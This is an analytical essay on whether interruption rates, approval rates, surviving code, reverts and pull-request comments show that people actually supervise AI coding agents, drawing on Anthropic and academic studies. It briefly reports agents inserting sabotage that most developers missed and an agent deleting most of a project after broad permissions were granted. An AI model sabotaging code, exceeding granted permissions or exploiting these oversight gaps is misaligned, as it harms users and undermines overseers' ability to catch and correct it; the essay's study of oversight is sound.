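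*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports response times from everyday work, though for a different kind of AI suggestion. It studies customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, who could use suggestions from a generative AI system in their chats with customers. The researchers divided the staff into five groups by performance. The groups' average decision times ranged from 6.1 to 7.7 seconds, and an analysis of 73,659 chats that adjusted for the day and other factors found no clear differences between them. But one group followed 40% of the suggestions that fitted the problem identified in the chat, while the other four followed between 19% and 27%. Overall, staff followed 22.8% of the suggestions that fitted the problem and 19.1% of those that didn't.

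## Do interruptions show that users are watching the agent?

A user who has switched on auto-approve sees no permission prompts, so an analyst can't measure approval rate or dwell time. The log still records interruptions, which look like better evidence of supervision than a click on "yes", because an agent on auto-approve carries on if the user does nothing.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. That advice has less support if the interruptions have other causes.

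### What Anthropic found

The analysis draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but it sees API tool calls separately and can't reliably link them into sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't inspect the data themselves, so Claude read it and sorted it into categories. The researchers checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

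Both auto-approval and interruptions became more common with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely have a reason to stop the agent partway through. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have a better sense of when to do so. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action.

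Staying in that position gets harder as agents work for longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was under 25 minutes in late September 2025 and had nearly doubled by early January 2026. Agents also write code faster than people can read it. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, someone watching live could read 10% to 29% of the code as it appears.

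### What a user must have seen before interrupting

Claude also grouped a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. The table lists the five reasons Anthropic published, which cover 68% of the interruptions. The last column is an assessment of what each reason implies.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What the user must have seen |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | For a correction, an action or message that showed the mistake; for missing context, possibly nothing |
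| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | That the agent was still running |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Some of the agent's output |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing the code | 7% | Roughly how far the work had got |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Nothing |

Corrections are the best evidence that users read actions. Someone who stops the agent to say "that's the production database" has seen what it was about to change. But Anthropic groups corrections with missing context, and a user can add a forgotten detail just after sending the request, without having read any actions. The second group also mixes users who find the agent's work excessive, and have probably looked at it, with users who think the agent has frozen, and may have seen only that it hadn't finished.

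If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt about 3 turns in 100 to correct the agent or add context (32% of 9%). Even if every unlisted reason were also a correction, the figure would be about 6 in 100. Claude inferred the reasons from the session, and it would have had little evidence when a user stopped the agent without explaining why.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. These reasons suggest closer attention, since developers could hardly notice such problems without looking at the agent's work, though some may have looked only after the agent had finished.

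An interruption at least shows that the user was present. When Anthropic announced auto mode, it noted that the default approval prompts stop people from starting a large task and walking away. Auto-approve removes those prompts, so an analyst can't assume that the user is there.

### When objections move from the prompt to the interrupt key

Suppose a user reads every action and objects to 4 in every 100. With permission prompts, the log shows 4 refusals and no interruptions. If the same user switches on auto-approve, there are no prompts to refuse, so they interrupt the agent instead. The interruption rate rises from 0 to 4 per 100 actions, even though the user notices just as much as before.

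This substitution could account for the whole increase that Anthropic found. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rates are

*new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%*

*experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%*

A rate of 21% is plausible because one turn contains many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports an average of around 10 actions per user message. A user who objects to slightly more than 2 in 100 actions would interrupt about 21% of turns of that length.

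Part of Anthropic's argument can still hold if interruptions replace refusals, since a user who objects just as often without prompts is still supervising. But the interruption rate can't show that users object just as often. Someone who used to refuse 10 actions in 100 and now interrupts 4 would also have a higher interruption rate, although they now miss more than half of what they used to catch. To rule this out, an analyst would need refusals and interruptions together, per 100 actions, for the same people before and after they switched to working without prompts.

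Even if users notice as much as before, they are less protected because commands now run without their approval. The computer can delete a folder before the user finishes reading the command.

Some products also record refusals and interruptions in the same way. According to a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Interrupted terminal tool result can't distinguish “cancelled at approval prompt” vs “cancelled mid-execution”*, the agent receives the same message, that the user interrupted a command, whether the user dismisses the permission prompt or stops a running command. A reply confirmed the problem, and the only workaround it offered was to check the elapsed time. If a command that normally takes one second sat for 33 seconds, it was almost certainly waiting for approval. A researcher who counted interruptions from these messages would include many refusals, and might see no change in the count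 when a user switched to auto-approve.

Plans may cause similar confusion. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. The call Claude Code uses to hand over a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. They conclude that users often redirect the agent just before it carries out a plan. By then the user has probably read at least part of the plan, but didn't have to be watching the agent work, because it had stopped to ask for a decision.

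### Harder tasks, longer turns and heavier users

Anthropic names two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so new users start out supervising through approval prompts whether or not they would have chosen to. Part of the apparent change in strategy may come from people changing a setting they never liked.

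Turns may also get longer as users gain experience, giving them more chances to interrupt. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a message from a user Claude rated a novice at the task led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If both object to 1 action in 100, the novice will interrupt about 5% of turns and the expert about 11%. That increase is larger than the one Anthropic observed, even though both users in this example pay the same attention to each action.

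The comparison is rough because a person can know a subject well and be new to Claude Code. The gap is also smaller when Anthropic compares similar work by people in similar occupations. Each step on its five-point expertise scale then adds 9% to the number of actions. From the lowest level to the highest, that would turn 5 actions into 7 and a 5% interruption rate into about 7%. If account age worked like expertise, longer turns could explain about half of the rise.

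The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. If such people interrupted 9% of turns from their first week, the curve would rise as lighter users dropped out of the data, even though nobody had changed their habits. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy that developers grant varies much more between people than between activities, which fits this explanation. Following the same users over time would show whether they start to interrupt more.

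A company could measure watching more directly by planting test actions in auto-approved sessions and recording whether the user stops the agent. If it also planted the same commands in sessions where users approve actions themselves, it could compare how often users catch them in each case.

### Why the absence of an interruption says so little

Most turns end without an interruption even when the user is watching closely, because most turns contain nothing worth stopping. Suppose that a user who is watching interrupts 10% of turns, and a user who isn't watching interrupts 1%, perhaps after coming back to find the agent still busy. An interruption then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise an analyst's estimate that the user is watching from 50% to 91%. A turn without an interruption has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91, which would lower the estimate only from 50% to 48%.

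A long run of uninterrupted turns could be stronger evidence. After 20 of them, the same analyst would put the chance that the user is watching at 13%, if each turn counts as independent evidence. But this estimate assumes that watching users interrupt 10% of turns, and that rate depends on how often the agent does something they would stop. If the agent is so reliable that they interrupt only 1% of turns, the same rate as users who aren't watching, even a thousand uninterrupted turns would be no evidence of who was watching.

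People can also be at the screen and miss the problem. *ParallelPilot* cites a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, where 94% failed to detect sabotage the agent had inserted. When a monitoring system gave explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code. A log of those sessions would contain few objections, even though the developers were taking part in the work.

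Sometimes the agent stops before the user has a reason to interrupt. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before an action (11%). A user who expects these questions can reasonably do something else until Claude asks one.

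Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in SWE-chat, where users interrupted 4.5% of turns and Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3%. The two studies cover different users and may have counted different things as questions.

A change in how often users intervene is hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this to mean that its staff needed to step in less often. But less attentive users would produce the same drop, as with the falling refusal rate. In an invented example, the agent causes 9 problems per session and staff act on 60% of them, which gives 5.4 interventions. Interventions fall to 3.3 if a better agent causes only 5.5 problems and staff still act on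 60% of them, or if the agent still causes 9 and staff act on only 37%.

The doubled success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved, but it isn't conclusive. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and it might have missed the same faults that users missed. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, whereas Anthropic doesn't limit the intervention figures to those tasks. Even if the agent did improve, staff could also have been watching less.

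The fall in interruptions among Anthropic's staff also shows why a rise among customers is ambiguous. If more interruptions meant more watching, the fall would mean that the staff were watching less. An analyst can avoid that conclusion only by taking into account how often the agent went wrong, and that information is missing for the customers.

### Complaints after the agent has finished

Users can also wait for the agent to finish and then object in their next message. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, about ten times as many. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so the agent would often have finished before the user had read much.

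Baumann and colleagues measured the two rates differently. An interruption is an event that the agent's log marks as such. To identify pushback, they had a small language model read each remaining message with the conversation before it and choose one of four labels:

- **correction**: the user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes direction;
- **rejection**: the user refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead;
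- **failure report**: the user says that the result doesn't work;
- **non-pushback**: the user moves on to a new task, builds on the work or asks a question.

The label "correction" is broad enough to include a user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" after the agent has done exactly what they asked. The model was also instructed to favor classifying a doubtful message as pushback if it contained words such as "undo", "wrong" or "broken".

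The model correctly identified whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 messages whose labels two human annotators had agreed on, and it chose the correct one of the four labels in 67. If its mistakes ran about equally in both directions, the true pushback rate would be close to 45.7%. If they were all false alarms, the rate would be about 25%, and if they were all misses, about 67%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking labels from language models at face value. But even 25% is more than five times the interruption rate, so users still likely object much more often after a turn than during it.

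Many of these complaints may be based only on the outcome. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. The user had checked the program but may not have looked at any of the agent's commands or code. If the agent had also deleted a file that the feature didn't need, the screenshot wouldn't have shown the deletion.

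Pushback was most common, at a rate of 74%, on two topics. One was work on user interfaces. Users can see the result of that work for themselves, which may explain the pushback, but agents may also be worse at visual design. The other was fixing problems with version-control records, and most of those messages came from a single project.

Even when a program has no visible interface, developers may not need to read the code to complain about it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer who works this way will complain only when a test fails, whatever else the agent did.

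Other objections do show that the user noticed a particular action the agent took. One SWE-chat user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent off for committing a change too early.

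An analyst with the text of the messages could therefore sort objections by what they refer to. "You ran the migration twice" is evidence that the user read the agent's actions, and "it still crashes" is evidence that they tried the program. Trying the program is a valuable check, and Dhanorkar and colleagues count review after the work as one of four forms of oversight, alongside setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and monitoring it live. But testing the result comes too late to prevent an action that can't be undone, and it finds only the effects the user thinks to test.

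### Human involvement in agents built by other companies

Anthropic's API data cover more than Claude Code, although software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. In a sample of 998,481 calls, Claude classified 73% as appearing to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without help.

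Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more independence. Anthropic can't check the second reason, because the API data don't show how long a person has been using an agent.

All of these percentages are upper bounds. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it was nearly always right when it classified a record as having no human involvement, but sometimes wrong when it classified one as having some. A record can contain text written by a person even when nobody is steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates an online forum processes messages from people who may not know it exists.

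This kind of error could also hide part of the difference between simple and complex tasks. If Claude wrongly reported involvement in 20% of the cases where no human took part, the true figures would be about 84% and 59%, and the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 25. (The 20% is invented, since Anthropic doesn't give an error rate in its main text.)

Even correct labels would show only that someone took part in the task. A person who writes detailed instructions and then leaves for lunch is involved, but can't stop the agent while they are out. Anthropic also can't see whether companies that build agents on the API have staff review the work later. The 67% for complex tasks could therefore include cases where the person involved never looked at what the agent did, and the other 33% could include work that someone carefully checked afterward.

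## What do later edits, reverts and surviving code show?

A user who dislikes an agent's code can also edit it, delete it or leave it out of the next commit (a set of changes saved to the project's history). This takes more effort than pressing "yes", so it looks like good evidence that the user read the code. Surviving code is harder to interpret, because users keep both lines they have checked and found correct and lines they have never looked at.

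### How SWE-chat measures surviving code

SWE-chat, the Stanford dataset of almost 18,000 agent sessions, links the code an agent wrote to the code that ended up in the project. Its September 2026 version covers 589 users and more than 700 repositories (projects with their full history). The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves a transcript of each session, links it to the resulting commits and attributes every committed line to the human or the agent. They are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, so private company projects may differ.

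Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's file changes in order and labelled each line as the agent's or as already there. They then compared the result with the committed file and calculated two rates:

*coding efficiency = agent lines that survive into the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced*

*code survival rate = agent lines that survive into the commit ÷ agent lines still there when the agent finished*

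When an agent replaces lines it wrote earlier, the coding efficiency falls but the code survival rate does not. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the user reads them and tells it to redo 40, and the user then commits the resulting 100 lines. The coding efficiency is 100 ÷ 140, or 71%, but the code survival rate is 100%. The survival rate would also be 100% if the user had committed the original 100 lines without reading them. According to Baumann and colleagues, agents typically overwrite their own code after the user has objected to it, so the code survival rate leaves out one of the main ways users act on what they find.

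The table shows what happened to the lines that agents produced, excluding sessions in which the user wrote all the committed code. In collaborative sessions, the agent wrote some of the committed lines but less than 99%, and in vibe coding sessions it wrote nearly all of them. The figures for lines that users overwrote come from subtraction.

| | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
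| Survived into the commit (coding efficiency) | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| User overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| User deleted them or left them out | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Code survival rate | 65.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% |

Users discarded about 11 times as many lines as they rewrote by hand, so counting only edits would miss most of what users did to the code. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 of the deletions to see whether users had just moved the code elsewhere. In 92 cases nothing similar appeared in the commit, so most deletions were discards. But a user who no longer wants a feature can discard a whole file without reading it. The table may also count some of the agent's deletions as the user's, if the replay misses files that the agent removes with a shell command such as "rm".

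Survival also doesn't always reflect a decision by the user, because agents often make the commit themselves. In turns that ended without an interruption, the agent's last tool call was most often a version-control command, such as one that commits or uploads the work. A line can therefore be committed before the user has seen it, and it still counts as surviving if the user reads and deletes it the next day.

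The data also leave out the most complete rejections, because when a user abandons everything the agent wrote, there is no commit and the transcript never reaches the dataset. If abandoned work made up 10% of all the lines agents produced, the true coding efficiency would be about 53% instead of 59.4%. The table also covers only the 47.7% of sessions to which Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously match lines.

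### Why more code survives in vibe coding

Baumann and colleagues warn that more code may survive in vibe coding because the output is better targeted or because users scrutinize it less. The same simple model used for acceptance rates shows that survival rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose users keep every line they don't check and discard every unwanted line they do check. If half of all lines are unwanted in both kinds of session, the survival rates imply that users check 75% of lines in collaborative sessions and 60% in vibe coding. But if only 40% of lines are unwanted in vibe coding, the same rates imply that users check 75% in both.

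Part of the gap may come from how the categories are defined. If a user corrects 5 of the agent's 100 lines by hand, the agent has written 95% of the commit and the session counts as collaborative. If the same user reads the next 100 lines just as closely and finds nothing to correct, that session counts as vibe coding. This sorting puts some of the best agent output into the vibe coding group, even if users check every session in the same way.

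Users in vibe coding sessions pushed back about as often as users in other sessions. This is some evidence that they weren't paying much less attention, although users can object to a result without reading any code.

A rise in code survival over time is as ambiguous as a rising approval rate. Coding efficiency was 44.3% in SWE-chat's first release in April 2026 and 59.4% in September. Over the same period, the dataset grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the two figures cover different people using a different mix of agents.

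### More security findings in vibe-coded commits

If users in vibe coding sessions kept more code because they checked less, more flaws should end up in their commits. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the findings that appeared only afterwards, in files that the commit had changed. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 in commits that humans wrote themselves. The rate in collaborative commits was 0.15.

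The flaw rate in vibe-coded commits is a good reason to check them more carefully. It doesn't measure how much of the code users read, because it depends on both how many flaws the agent writes and how many the user catches. A rate of 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines could mean that agents write 0.47 and users catch none, or that agents write 0.94 and users catch half.

Users can also read a flawed line and see nothing wrong with it. A third of the findings came from one rule about GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project. The rule flags jobs that refer to someone else's component by a version label, because the owner could later attach that label to different code. Many competent developers use such labels, so a user could read the file carefully and still commit it.

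The low rate in collaborative commits looks more encouraging for human involvement, since agents wrote part of that code too. But the two groups may have been writing different kinds of code. Someone starting a new web application with an agent will add more automated jobs and more code that handles input from strangers than someone fixing a calculation.

The line counts also look odd. Semgrep's overall rate was 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human rate. If that figure pools the same commits, vibe-coded commits contain at most about 6% of the added lines, even allowing for rounding, although vibe coding accounts for 41% of sessions. The other sessions would then have added far more lines each. Very large commits often contain data or copied libraries, and if Semgrep finds little in those, they would lower the rate whether or not anyone checked the code.

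### What an edit says about when the user checked

An edit can show that a user checked code after accepting it. In the Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers put off checking about 60 of the 348 suggestions they accepted (17%). They later edited 53% of these, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had verified first.

Suppose that programmers had verified all of the other 288 suggestions before accepting them. The expected numbers of edits are then

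*deferred: 60 × 0.53 ≈ 32*

*verified first: 288 × 0.18 ≈ 52*

Programmers had accepted 32 of the 84 edited suggestions (38%) before checking them. The rate was 17% across all suggestions and about 11% for those left unedited, so an edit is some evidence that the programmer deferred checking.

The assumption about the other 288 suggestions is a simplification, because programmers accepted some of them (about 70, by the earlier estimate) while writing code, testing or doing something else. If programmers edited these as often as the deferred ones, the chance that a suggestion had gone unchecked before acceptance would be 63% for edited suggestions, compared with 37% for all accepted suggestions.

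An edit can be a sign of late checking, and under the more complicated assumption it is fairly strong evidence. But under the simpler assumption, most edits are still to code that the programmer had already verified. A programmer who fully understands a suggestion may accept it and then edit it because changing one variable name is quicker than typing the whole line.

These figures also come from short completions. When an agent writes 300 lines and the user edits one of them, the edit is evidence that the user looked at that line and perhaps those around it. An analyst who counted the whole change as checked would include lines the user may never have seen.

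### What prompts a revert

A revert restores the code to what it was before a change. Suppose an agent rewrites a program's login page and the user reverts the change the next morning. The user may have read the new code and noticed that it stores passwords unencrypted. An automated test may have failed overnight, or the program may have crashed when the user tried to log in. A colleague may have read the code and objected. Or the team may have decided to buy a login service instead, in which case there may have been nothing wrong with the agent's code.

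The project's history can contain the same revert whatever prompted it. If the user noticed the passwords, they read the code. If a colleague noticed them, the colleague read the code, but the user may not have. A failed test or a crash can lead to a revert without anyone reading the code, and a revert prompted by a change of plan is not evidence about the code.

There is little direct evidence on how common each reason is, but several studies have examined why projects reject agents' pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into a project, which other developers can comment on before someone merges or closes it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent pull requests by cause. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of them, and another 31% failed for reasons such as being replaced by a newer pull request. Problems with the code accounted for 22%, and the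 implementation was incorrect in only 3%.

Other samples also contain many rejections that have little to do with the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 17.3% of 306 rejected fixes had been inactive for long periods. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes most rejections to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. Maintainers often don't record a reason. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), they had closed 38.8% of the rejected pull requests without explanation, and only 4.1% of rejections cited failed or insufficient tests.

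These percentages don't apply directly to reverts. Faults probably cause a larger share of reverts than of failed pull requests, because a pull request can fail when everyone forgets about it, but someone has to choose to revert code. To find out why a user reverted something, an analyst should look at what happened just before. A revert one minute after a failed test was probably a response to the test. If the user's message names a particular line, they have at least seen that line.

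### How long to wait before counting

An analyst who counts later changes has to decide when to stop. Mozannar and colleagues suggest looking at accepted code after about ten minutes, and SWE-chat stops at the commit. A short window misses people who check late, while a long one includes many changes unrelated to checking.

Over time, the changes a user makes after checking an agent's code become hard to tell apart from ordinary development, even though they are still in the data. Suppose a careful user reads an agent's lines and changes 10% of them on the first day, while a careless user changes none. Ordinary development then changes another 0.2% of the original lines each day for both. After 100 days, 30% of the careful user's lines have changed, compared with 20% of the careless user's.

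Changes continue for months in real projects. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, so every line was tracked for at least five months. Among the lines that were eventually changed or deleted, the median time to the change was about 40 days. A two-week window would miss more than half of these changes. But someone who changes a line after 40 days is rarely finishing a postponed check. Of the commits that modified agents' code, 38.3% made improvements or added features, and 35.6% fixed bugs. A bug fix may also have started with a customer's crash report rather than a check of the code.

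The result also depends on whether the analyst gives equal weight to each pull request or to each line. With pull requests weighted equally, developers had modified 38.0% of the code from Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer, and 34.5% of human code by the end of the study. With lines weighted equally, the figures are 23.6% for Devin and 30.1% for human code. Devin's figure is lower by this method because a single pull request contributed 41.6% of its lines. Devin's code therefore looks less durable than human code by the first method and more durable by the second.

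Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), tested many such choices. If every line counts as independent evidence, developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. Once the calculation allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed a clear difference. Anyone interpreting such a difference as a sign of how well people check first needs to rule out the method as its cause.

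When each pull request is weighted equally, developers later modified 24.1% of the code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, compared with 34.5% of human-written code. Even if this difference is reliable, it could reflect either more checking or less. Developers may have checked the agents' code so well before merging it that there was less left to fix, or nobody may have looked at it since. The tasks may also have been of a kind that rarely needs revisiting.

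### Pull requests merged without a comment

Comments on pull requests might show whether people checked the code before merging it. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests people opened with an agent's help, pull requests from agents' own accounts, and ordinary human ones, from the same projects and period. It counted how many received no comment or review from anyone except the author and AI bots. The table covers merged pull requests, and its averages combine the paper's figures for contributors with different shares of the project's code.

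| Who opened the pull request | Merged | No comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, with an agent's help | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |
| A person, without a known agent | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |

Other people commented on or reviewed nearly every merged pull request from agents' own accounts. If developers were simply accepting agents' code without checking it, those pull requests should also have lacked comments and reviews. Pull requests without either were common only when a person had opened them, and that person may already have checked the code, so the 79.0% is less alarming than it looks.

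In the intended Codex workflow, Rahman and colleagues explain, a developer starts a task in Codex and reviews the result before opening the pull request, so the review leaves no comment on GitHub. Codex produced 87% of the agent pull requests in AIDev, the dataset they used. Gao and colleagues also used AIDev but studied only its more popular repositories, where Codex's share may be different.

People can also respond to an agent's code by changing it. Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged agent pull requests and found that a human had made substantive changes alongside the agent in 71 of them (22%). Someone who does that has probably read at least part of the agent's code, even if they leave no comment.

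Smaller or simpler changes would also need less discussion. Gao and colleagues suspect that people mostly used agents for easy tasks, but they didn't compare task types. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average, although the difference was clear only for Copilot and Codex. It similarly suggests that these pull requests may be narrower in scope and so quicker to assess.

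Gao and colleagues found that among contributors who owned none of the project's existing code, 87% of merged pull requests made with an agent had no outside comment, and they took an average of about four hours to merge. Many of these contributors may have been team members with permission to merge their own work. The study measured ownership just before each project's first agent pull request, so someone who joined the team a week later counts as owning no code. The figures therefore don't establish that projects were accepting strangers' code unread.

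A missing comment on a pull request is weaker evidence that nobody reviewed it if people review inside the agent's product rather than on GitHub. Suppose that nobody comments without reviewing, and that reviewers stay silent 20% of the time, which is roughly the rate for human pull requests. An analyst who starts with a 50% chance of a review and sees no comment would lower that estimate to 17%. If people review inside the agent's product and stay silent on GitHub 80% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 44%.

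A developer can check code carefully and merge it without commenting, so the missing comments are better evidence that nobody else took part. A developer who reviews an agent's code alone may overlook the same things they left out of the request, and a colleague might have caught them. When reviewers do discuss AI-generated code, they seem to find plenty to talk about. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites research showing that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing of AI-generated pull requests, while people often steer the agent instead of reviewing independently. A long exchange of comments can therefore involve very little reading by people.

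## Which actions and checks never appear in the approval record?

The approval record gains an entry only when an agent asks for consent and someone answers. It therefore leaves out actions that run without a prompt and checks that users make in other programs. Even when there is an entry, the prompt may not have shown what the action would do.

### Actions that run without a prompt

Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that Codex, Cursor and OpenCode let their built-in tools edit project files without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked first. An approval rate for Codex therefore leaves out these edits, which the rate for Claude Code includes.

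In Manual mode, one of several permission modes, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before most edits and shell commands. It doesn't prompt for a built-in set of read-only commands, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

Users then remove many of the remaining prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, a program that runs whatever code it receives. If both figures are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule (48 of the 49.5 points) had written one that lets almost anything run. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

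Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both people who once silenced the prompt for a test command and people who bypass every prompt every day. Anthropic's session data is a better guide to how much work runs unprompted. It shows that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where nearly everything runs without a prompt or a classifier. This fits the company's earlier finding that full auto-approve becomes more common as users gain experience. If the 97% approval rate comes from about the same months, a quarter of sessions may have contributed almost nothing to it.

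### How one approval covers later actions

Suppose an agent asks to run "npm test", the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. Besides a plain "yes", Claude Code offers to stop asking about "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for anything that follows. Anthropic says this choice creates a permanent rule for that repository, whereas the same choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends. The option appears only if the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. The rule is fairly narrow, but "npm test" runs whatever script the project lists under that name, and that script can change after the user's approval.

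A rule that allows every Python command is far broader. Suppose an agent asks to run a ten-line Python script that counts words. The user reads the script, sees that it is harmless and adds a rule allowing any command that begins with "python". The user has checked only this script but has consented to every later Python command. The rule matches only the start of a command, and Python can do nearly anything on the machine that the user can. The agent can later run Python code that deletes a folder or sends a password file to a stranger's server. It doesn't need permission to create a file, because it can put that code in the command itself.

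Permissions can also outlast the task they were meant for. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Teams can share Claude Code permission settings through version control, so rules can apply to people who never saw the original prompt.

Rules also change the approval rate of the prompts that remain. The rule in the earlier example covered only commands that the user always approved, but a broad rule can also cover commands that the user would have refused. Suppose an agent proposes 200 shell commands a week to a user who reads them all. The user refuses 2 of the 150 Python commands and 4 of the other 50. The user then allows all Python commands, and the agent proposes the same mix the next week.

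| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user answers | 200 | 50 |
| Prompts the user refuses | 6 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 92% |
| Unwanted commands that run | 0 | 2 |
| Share of commands the user decides on | 100% | 25% |

An analyst who saw only the approval rate might think the user had become more careful, even though two unwanted commands now run. If all 6 refused commands had been Python commands, the approval rate would have risen to 100% instead.

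The share of all actions that reached a prompt, in the last row of the table, is more informative than the approval rate. A company could calculate this share from telemetry like Claude Code's, which labels decisions that came from settings or from permission granted earlier. Anthropic's August post gives the approval rate for prompts but not this share.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for its Team plan. Anthropic extended it to the individual Pro plan in May and to all Claude Code users by 10 July, though users still had to switch it on.

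On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*, on the website 9to5Mac, that the change had taken effect. Enterprise customers and API users of Claude Code still had to opt in.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the built-in default in Claude Code from version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and through every provider. There is no reversal in Anthropic's release notes for 30 October to 10 November.

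Auto mode removes most prompts, and the classifier doesn't review file reads or most edits inside the project folder. As a result, neither a person nor the classifier checks an ordinary edit before the agent makes it.

The prompts that users still see are unusual. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user until they approve an action. Any approval at that point comes after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. An analyst who pooled these prompts with the routine ones from Manual mode would be averaging two very different kinds of decision.

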